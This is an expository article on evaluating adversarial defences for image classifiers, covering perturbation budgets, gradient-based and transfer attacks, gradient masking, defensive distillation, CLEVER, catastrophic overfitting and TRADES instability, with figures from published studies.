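# Gradient masking and incomplete attacks in the evaluation of adversarial defences

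## What an attack on a defence can and cannot measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph and the classifier is a neural network. The attacker shifts the colour of each pixel by an amount a person would hardly notice, and the network mislabels a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013 and have since found it in malware detection, reinforcement learning and language processing, though they still measure it mostly in image classification.

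A defence is a change to the network, or to what surrounds it, that is meant to make adversarial inputs rare or hard to find. To judge a defence, researchers attack it and count the images the network still classifies correctly. That count depends on the attack as much as on the defence, so a high count alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is poor.

### Budgets and robust accuracy

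A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these numbers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial image. If the classifier labels an image x correctly, an altered version of x is adversarial when it is still a valid image, it lies within a distance ε of x, and the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget.

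Measuring the distance between two images requires a norm, a rule that turns the changes to 3,072 separate values into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε may alter every value in the image as long as none moves by more than ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench, a public league table of defended models, fixes the L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (eight steps on the 0–255 scale in which image files store colour) and the L2 budget at 0.5 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). These budgets permit quite different attacks. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget.

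*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains with only a linear model why changes this small matter. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n values moves by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255, the total rises by about 96 times the average weight, while moving one value across its whole range, from black to full brightness, would change the total by about one average weight.

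No norm matches what people notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-bounded attacks "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a network that fails under such a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the worst change the budget permits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it in terms of the shortest distance from each image to a misclassification. Call that distance d\*(x). Then:

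robust accuracy at ε = (number of test images with d\*(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation has d\* = 0 and never counts towards robust accuracy. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows, and the curves of different models can cross. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the value RobustBench uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

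Computing d\* exactly is usually intractable. Ordinary accuracy can be estimated by averaging over a sample of images, but robust accuracy also requires a search, for each image, over everything the attacker might do to it. Random trials are a poor substitute for this search. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore run an attack and report accuracy under that attack, which they also call robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives this second usage as the standard one and warns that the figure is sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack.

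"Robust accuracy" can therefore mean accuracy under a particular attack or, in the strict sense, accuracy under the worst perturbation the budget allows. The most robust model that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. Its robust accuracy in the strict sense is at most 75.28%.

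### How the attacks work

Most attacks follow a gradient. Training a classifier requires a loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is large when a network with parameters θ gives a low score to the correct label y for image x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 3,072 values increases. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

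The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient for each value, +1 or −1, and moves every value by the whole budget. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the L-infinity limit could do more damage. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM is exactly the worst case. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate of one such model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear, however, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide once the image has moved the full distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed for speed and was never meant to find the smallest possible change.

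Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Suppose one colour value is 120 in the original image, on the 0–255 scale. With a budget of 8, it may range from 112 to 128. If the attack starts from a random value of 125 and uses a step of 2, the first upward step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. The attack updates all the other values in the same way at the same time. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

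Mądry and colleagues found decent evidence that PGD searches well. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They granted that isolated, much higher peaks might still exist. Their evidence also came from their own networks, and PGD was less reliable against later defences. Croce and Hein traced its failures to its fixed step size and the loss function usually used with it.

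The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the question round. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the greatest damage within it, whereas this attack asks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 version it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are logits, the raw class scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. The term ℓ is positive while another class outscores t, and it falls as t pulls ahead. The setting κ determines how far ahead t must get before ℓ stops falling, so a larger κ gives examples that the network misclassifies more confidently.

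The result depends on c, which sets how much weight the attack gives to misclassification relative to distance. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and the label stays correct. If c is too large, the attack reaches the wrong label but changes the image more than it needs to. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. They find c by binary search, separately for each image. The attack outputs a distance for each image, and an evaluator can calculate accuracy at any ε from the share of distances that exceed it.

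They also compared seven ways of writing the misclassification term. The best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three, and the worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often.

An attacker who cannot get gradients from a network can use those of a substitute network to make adversarial examples, then try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack. It often works, even between networks with different designs and training data, but success depends on how similar the networks are. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warn that a defended model may resist transferred examples only because it is vulnerable to different ones.

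Mądry and colleagues ran nearly all of these attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on adversarial examples, with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
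| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who had tried only examples from the ordinary copy would have reported a network that adversarial examples barely touch.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test defences against three kinds of attacker, using a division from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues. A zero-knowledge, or oblivious, attacker doesn't know that a defence exists and builds examples against the undefended network. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the defence and its training method, but has neither the trained parameters nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the parameters. The literature calls this white-box access.

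The right test depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. For an oblivious attacker, the evaluator runs a strong attack on the undefended network and checks how the defence handles the resulting adversarial examples. For an attacker with limited knowledge, the evaluator trains a substitute by the same recipe on separate data, attacks it with full access, and tries the resulting examples on the real defence. For an attacker with perfect knowledge, the evaluator has to write a new loss function that covers the classifier and the defence together. Carlini and Wagner found this the hardest part, because the obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was. An attack designed this way, after the defence is complete and against all of it, is called an adaptive attack.

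Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep secret only something small and easy to replace, such as a key. They see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker, who is unaware of the defence, and call surviving one a bare minimum. The 2017 paper had included that attacker only to show that some defences failed even there. By 2019 its authors regretted not making this clear and asked others to stop citing the paper in support of such tests.

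### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack produces an altered image, and anyone can check that the change is within the budget and that the classifier gives the wrong label. This evidence holds however crude the method was. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of settings, found nothing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state that one way around a defence is enough to break it, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

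Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of 100 test images and leaves the other 60 correctly classified. Robust accuracy on those images is then at most 60%. If a better attack on the same network leaves only 10 correct, robust accuracy is at most 10%. The 60% figure was a valid upper bound but far too high as an estimate. The 10% figure may also be too high, since the true value could be anything from 0 to 10%. If the weaker attack broke three of the ten images that the stronger one missed, the bound drops to 7%, because an image counts as robust only if no attack succeeds on it.

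Carlini and Wagner distinguish attacks, which give an upper bound on robustness, from proofs, which give a lower bound and are much harder to carry out. If someone proved that four of the hundred images keep their label under every permitted change, the true figure would lie between 4% and 7%. For most defences no useful proof exists, so evaluators have only the upper bound from attacks.

Uesato and colleagues call this gap the model's obscurity to an attack. They define it as the true adversarial risk, or expected loss, minus the risk that the attack measures. Because they work with risk rather than accuracy, an attack gives a lower bound instead of an upper bound. In the 100-image example, the network's obscurity to the first attack, measured in accuracy, is at least 53 percentage points. Testing on 10,000 images would reduce the sampling error but not the error from the weak attack, which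 always has the same sign and so does not average out.

Gaps of this size do occur. Uesato and colleagues reduced one CIFAR-10 defence's accuracy under attack from 75% to under 10%, and one ImageNet defence's from 75% to 0%. These cases might have been hand-picked, so the broader survey by Croce and Hein is better evidence of how common the problem was. Croce and Hein attacked over 50 models from 35 papers, and the stronger version of their set of attacks gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one model. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

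Using a standard set of attacks helps, but the results can't show whether the set was strong enough. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack offers no way to tell how far its result is from the worst case. They propose running a large pool of attacks, recording the smallest successful change to each image, and scoring any other attack by how close it comes to those records. This is a better reference point, but it still depends on the attacks in the pool, so it will leave out any adversarial example that all of them miss.

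### Three ways to leave part of a defence unattacked

A deployed system may have a filter that cleans the image, for instance by removing noise, a classifier that labels it, and a detector (a second model or test) that rejects it if it looks adversarial. An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. Capitals in the diagram mark the part that each faulty test fails to attack.

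```
Complete system        image → filter → classifier → detector → label or rejection

Gradient masking       image → FILTER → classifier → detector
Unseen final network   image → filter → CLASSIFIER → detector
Detector left out      image → filter → classifier → DETECTOR
```

With gradient masking, an attack on the whole system may still fail to find adversarial examples that exist, because the model's gradients do not lead to them. The diagram shows the masking in the filter, which might round off pixel values and so leave the attack no gradient to follow, but the classifier can also mask gradients.

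An evaluation can mislead because the attack targets the wrong network. A designer makes adversarial examples on one network, retrains it to cope with them, and then tests the retrained network with more examples made on the original. The gradients may be good, but they belong to the original network, which nobody is going to deploy.

When the evaluator leaves the detector out of the attack's loss function, the attack optimises only for a wrong label. The detector then catches most of the resulting images, and its designer reports a high detection rate on images that were not optimised to evade it.

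One evaluation can contain several of these mistakes. A designer who retrains the classifier, adds a detector, and tests the result with images made on the original network has attacked neither the new classifier nor the detector.

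## How gradient masking hides adversarial examples

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar image in its training set. A tiny change to the image almost never alters which training image is most similar, so the label stays the same and the gradient is zero. A somewhat larger change in the right direction flips the label, so the classifier still has adversarial examples, but FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow towards them. Researchers had already found such examples by attacking a smoothed version of the classifier and trying the results on the original.

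The definition of an adversarial example does not involve gradients. If a defence changes a model's gradients but none of its predicted labels, the same adversarial examples still exist, and any rise in accuracy under attack means the attack failed to find them. Most defences also change some labels, so an evaluator has to run experiments to determine how much of the rise comes from each change.

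The term now covers more than missing gradients. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) applies it to gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer intended this. Athalye and colleagues call masking caused by a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and divide it into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

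### Saturated outputs

The simplest case needs only a classifier with two classes. Let m, the margin, be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the usual cross-entropy loss is −log σ(m). By the chain rule, the gradient of that loss with respect to the image is

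∇ₓL = −(1 − σ(m)) · ∇ₓm

The attacker uses the term ∇ₓm to find how each pixel affects the margin. The factor 1 − σ(m) only scales this term. At a margin of 5 the factor is about 0.0067, which is small but does not hinder the attack.

Multiplying both logits by 20 raises the margin to 100 and reduces the factor, 1 − σ(100), to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, the closest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so the computer rounds σ(100) to exactly 1. The computed factor is then zero, and so is every entry of the gradient.

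Multiplying both of the network's logits by 20 leaves the larger one larger, so the predicted label stays the same for every possible image. The scaled network therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original. With unlimited precision, FGSM would even produce the same ones, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and shrinking the gradient does not change them. In practice, the gradient rounds to zero once the margin between the logits reaches about 17, and FGSM then returns the original image unchanged. After the scaling, this happens to any image whose original margin was above about 0.87.

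The attacker can undo this masking by dividing the logits by 20 when computing the gradient, then testing the resulting image on the unmodified network.

Hidden layers can saturate too. Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli had proposed training networks so that their internal units operate at the extremes of their range, where a unit's output barely responds to its input. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained small networks this way. In a network with sigmoid units, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM left them unchanged, and accuracy under that attack was 96.6%.

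Brendel and Bethge then made a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, used its gradient to create adversarial images, and tested them on the original saturated network. Accuracy fell to 1.7%. A similar fix for networks with ReLU units, another common type, lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have access to the original code, so they could not rule out that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks differed in some important way.

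### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a better-known defence, and it ran into the same arithmetic. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

softmax(Z, T)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The designer first trains a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100. The teacher then labels the training images with probabilities instead of single answers, so a handwritten 7 might be labelled 80% seven and 20% one. The designer trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels at the same temperature, then sets the temperature back to 1 when the network is put into use.

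During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, and the network compensates by learning logits roughly 100 times larger. The division is removed at deployment, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The effect is the same as in the scaling example, with a factor of about 83 instead of 20.

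In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence resisted both FGSM and the attack on which its designers had first tested it. That original attack alters a small number of pixels, choosing them two at a time by their effect on the target class. On handwritten digits, distillation had cut its success rate to 0.45%. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence with a modified version of the attack. They divided the logits by T before taking the gradient of the softmax output, so that the gradient would not vanish, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed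 more pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no evidence that distillation added any security.

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the logits directly, so its gradient is not multiplied by 1 − σ(m). It reached 100% success on distilled networks under all three norms that Carlini and Wagner tried.

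One version of the pixel-choosing attack used logits, so rounding did not make its gradients vanish. It still failed because its scoring rule treated all changes in the logits as equally important. Moving the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities, whereas moving the leading logit from 10 to 0 has a huge effect. The attack therefore did not choose a pixel that raised the target class's logit by 10 if it also raised the least likely class's logit by 15. Larger logits made these irrelevant differences larger too.

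Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T gives FGSM a non-zero gradient, yet distillation still resisted the attack, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Papernot and colleagues ran FGSM on an undistilled substitute model, and the resulting examples fooled distilled networks at every temperature they tried. Adversarial examples therefore existed within reach of a single step, but the distilled network's own gradient evidently pointed in a less useful direction, even when its size was normal.

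In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that defensive distillation destroyed the gradients that attacks such as FGSM rely on, instead of reducing the model's error.

### A staircase under the CLEVER score

CLEVER, a score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to measure robustness without running attacks, which may be unreliable. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m, and the margin cannot fall by more than K for each unit of distance the image moves. Then no change smaller than m/K can flip the label. K is the local Lipschitz constant, the margin's steepest slope anywhere near the image. CLEVER estimates K from the gradients at randomly sampled points around the image.

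Goodfellow showed how to defeat the score. Take any undefended network g and put a staircase function in front of it, applied to each pixel value x:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

"Ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. With c = 255, every value above 127/255 and up to 128/255 becomes 128/255. The function is flat between jumps, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at isolated points, which random sampling will practically never hit. CLEVER therefore computes a gradient of zero at each sample and estimates K as zero, which implies that no change of any size would alter the label.

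The combined network is no more robust than g. Image files already store colour in steps of 1/255, so the staircase doesn't change an ordinary image. It also doesn't change an FGSM image computed on g with a budget of 8/255, because each value moves by exactly eight steps or stops at the minimum or maximum brightness. Any such image that fools g therefore also fools the combined network.

Weng and colleagues intended CLEVER only for functions whose slope has some finite limit, and a jump has none. Goodfellow responded by replacing each jump with a steep ramp of width δ. The slope is then finite, so the function meets CLEVER's conditions, but the designer can make the ramps as narrow as they like. If each ramp takes up one part in 300 million of its step, and CLEVER samples 1,000 points around a CIFAR-10 image, it samples about three million pixel values, and the chance that at least one of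 them lands on a ramp is around 1%. Yet the slope on a ramp is 300 million times that of a function that returns the pixel value unchanged.

Every function on a real computer is already a staircase, because finite precision makes it change in small jumps or not at all. Strictly speaking, then, no program meets CLEVER's conditions. Saturated units like those that Brendel and Bethge studied would give the same false reading. Goodfellow's main practical complaint is that someone with a high CLEVER score cannot tell from it whether the network is robust or the gradients are missing.

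### Using a substitute to expose masking

Attacks that use a substitute network avoid the problem because the substitute has its own gradients, even if the designer has masked the target's. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute without seeing the target's parameters or training data. They had the target label a small set of images and trained the substitute on those labels. Then they shifted each image in the direction that most changed the substitute's output, had the target label the shifted images, and trained the substitute again. After a few rounds, the substitute was useful for crafting adversarial examples. In their main demonstration, a digit classifier hosted online by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the examples they made this way.

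They then used the method on a defence they could control. They trained MNIST digit classifiers on FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of either 0.15 or 0.3 on the 0–1 pixel scale, and attacked each classifier with FGSM in two ways.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Errors on examples made directly on the model | Errors on examples made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
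| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker with full access to a model can do anything an outsider can, including training a substitute, so the best possible direct attack is at least as good as any transfer attack. When transferred examples do better, as in the second row, the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples within its budget. Here it missed them for at least 27.96% of the images, the difference between 71.25% and 43.29%. The model's own gradients led FGSM away from examples that could be found using another model's gradients.

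In the last row, the direct attack causes more errors than the attack through the substitute, which is the normal order. A model without gradient masking would produce this pattern because the direct attack has better information. But a masked model could also produce it if its gradients were poor and the substitute's were even less useful for attacking it. The row shows only that the true error rate at a budget of 0.4 is at least 29.56%.

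Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small changes masks gradients, while training against larger ones makes a model robust enough to prevent their black-box attack. The second conclusion was true of the attack they ran, but that was a single-step attack on one dataset. Even at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the transferred examples succeeded very slightly more often than the direct ones.

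### How single-step training weakens its own attack

Papernot and colleagues had found masking in models that nobody had designed to hide their gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out how training on FGSM examples can produce it. Adversarial training should choose the parameters θ that make the worst permitted loss as small as possible, on average over the training images:

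minimise over θ: average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

Finding that maximum is expensive, so single-step training puts the FGSM image, x_FGSM, in its place:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

In the second objective θ matters twice. It determines the loss on the attacked image and also the gradient that FGSM follows to produce that image. A flexible enough network can therefore bring the training loss close to zero in two quite different ways:

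- L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0, meaning that no permitted change does any harm;
- L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y), meaning that harmful changes exist and FGSM doesn't find them.

An example where the input is a single number shows how little the second solution requires. Suppose the budget is 1, and the loss rises very slightly just to the right of x, then drops to zero by x + 1, but is 5 at x − 1. The gradient at x points right, so FGSM moves the input to x + 1, where the loss is zero. Training then has nothing to correct, although a move of the same size to the left would fool the network.

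Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designer did not want. The derivation proves that such solutions exist, but it cannot show that training ends up in one.

For that they used two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both networks, an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, had been trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack that moves each image towards the class the network considers least likely, with a perturbation budget of 16/256.

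| Source of the adversarial examples | Errors, Inception v3 | Errors, Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary images) | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| The network itself | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| An undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| The network itself, after a random first step | 64.8% | 37.5% |

A direct attack on the Inception v3 network raised its error rate less than five percentage points above the ordinary level, while adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network raised it by more than fourteen. By the argument from Papernot's table, the larger effect of the transferred examples means that the network's gradients were masked.

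The last row comes from a fix to the attack that adds little computation. The attack first uses half its perturbation budget on a random step, which takes it out of the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and then uses the other half on one gradient step. Against the Inception v3 network, this worked better than two gradient steps, which gave an error rate of 58.3%. Near the original image, the network's gradient was therefore a worse guide than a random direction.

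Adversarial training increased the Inception v3 network's average gradient to 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an undefended network of the same design, whereas in the saturated networks the gradient had vanished. But the loss curved sharply near each image, so the gradient's direction was accurate for only a very short distance. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the undefended network, and 7% on the adversarially trained one.

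Adversarial training also made the single-step attack itself weaker. Examples generated from the undefended Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while those generated from the adversarially trained version gave it 31.1%. This rules out the idea that the network had simply learned to recognise single-step examples, because examples generated from it should then have fooled other networks as well as before.

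To find when gradient masking begins, Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, divided the loss on FGSM images by the loss on the originals throughout the training of a digit classifier. The ratio rose at first, then fell rapidly. After about 2,000 updates it stayed below 1, meaning that the FGSM images were easier for the network than the originals. As the ratio began to fall, the classifier's loss on FGSM images generated from a separate, normally trained network began to rise. Multi-step training showed neither effect. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts early in training but by very different amounts later.

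### Catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step training takes roughly ten times as much computation as single-step training, so single-step training remains attractive despite the risk of collapse, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weak attack used in training rather than to the training images. In that paper's CIFAR-10 run, it happened at about the thirteenth epoch (pass through the training data), when accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumped and accuracy against ten-step PGD suddenly dropped.

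*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The network resisted FGSM throughout, so the collapse did not show in the training loss. A low training loss with almost no robustness is expected at the degenerate minimum, and the paper likewise describes the collapse as ending in gradient masking.

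*Fast is better than free* guards against gradient masking in FGSM training by running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping when accuracy against PGD falls. The paper also recommends starting FGSM from a random point, which helps in some settings but does not always prevent masking. With steps larger than 11/255, the paper's networks ended up with 0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on their randomised attack and got over 90% accuracy against that attack, but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

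*SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including larger random noise, penalties that keep the gradient pointing the same way across the permitted region, and step sizes that adjust during training. None has solved the problem, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls catastrophic overfitting a central obstacle to fast adversarial training. Researchers also disagree about what triggers it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares FGSM perturbations to the trigger patterns of a backdoored network and attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions in which a single step can move an image. Limiting the size of the network's weights helped in its experiments, but training stayed unstable and catastrophic overfitting could return at any point.

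### Masking from private training

Masking can also arise when the designer is not trying to defend against adversarial examples. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one item in its training data. The standard training method for it caps the length of each item's contribution to an update at a set value, the clip norm, then adds random noise in proportion to that value. Earlier work by Nurislam Tursynbek and colleagues found that some settings of the clip norm and noise also seemed to make networks more robust.

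In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the PGD test on digit classifiers and got the same result. With high noise and a clip norm of 10, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps.

They then tried the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong. Within an L2 distance of 1, it succeeded on 19.1% of images for the ordinary network, and on 98.3% and 93.6% for the two private networks on which PGD had stalled. These rates are not directly comparable with PGD's, which were measured under an L-infinity budget, but the networks that had looked unusually robust were among the weakest against the boundary attack. The private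 networks were also weaker against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed distances of 0.29 and 0.50 to fool them on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network.

Boenisch and colleagues found that the private networks had more zero gradients than the ordinary network, and that their other gradients were much larger. In one layer, the private gradients ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 in the ordinary network. The effect depended on the network's design, since a second design trained with the same privacy settings showed no plateau under PGD.

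They could also cause masking deliberately by choosing the noise, clip norm and length of training. On three networks built this way, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed distances of 1.34 to 1.82, more than on the ordinary network, but the boundary attack succeeded within a distance of 1 on 80.7% to 95.3% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which had broken defensive distillation, could therefore make a masked network look more robust than it was.

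### Masking in TRADES

Multi-step training avoids the particular shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues derived, but it can still go wrong. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimises

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The KL in the second term measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the training attack searches for the change δ that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original image. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the two outputs close.

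Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Two runs with identical settings, differing only in the random seed, gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 24.3% | 12.2% |
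| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Researchers commonly use PGD accuracy to decide which version of a network to keep, but here it would have led them to choose the network that was about half as robust. Most of the difference came from Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It beat a gradient-based attack by more than 16 points even though it does not use gradients, so Li and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking.

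They trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least eight points above its Square Attack accuracy. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every setting tried. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, no setting had more than one unstable run. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 also removed the instability at β = 3, even with small batches. An accuracy published from a single run could therefore be misleading just because of the choice of seed.

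Li and colleagues' explanation resembles the degenerate minimum. The training attack is designed to push the network's outputs apart, while training is meant to pull them together, and the network can end up in a state where gradient-based attacks have difficulty separating them. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network did better on the attacked training images than on the clean ones, as Vivek and Babu saw in single-step training. This evidence is thinner than the counts because the close analysis follows one unstable run. Some runs also recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. Their remedy is to monitor how well the attack converges during training and add random noise to the images when it stops converging.

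### When examples do not transfer

A failed transfer attack, like any other failed attack, does not prove that a model is robust. The substitute may have learned different class boundaries from the target, or the attack may have fitted the perturbation too closely to the substitute. Adversarial examples made on a normally trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network barely affected the network itself, although direct attacks on it often succeeded.

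Researchers have mistaken failed transfers for evidence of robustness before. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, who built the adversarially trained Inception v3 network, knew that multi-step attacks could break it directly. But examples from those attacks did not transfer reliably, so they inferred that the network would be safe from attackers without access to it. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin, later showed that simpler single-step examples transferred well enough to disprove this.

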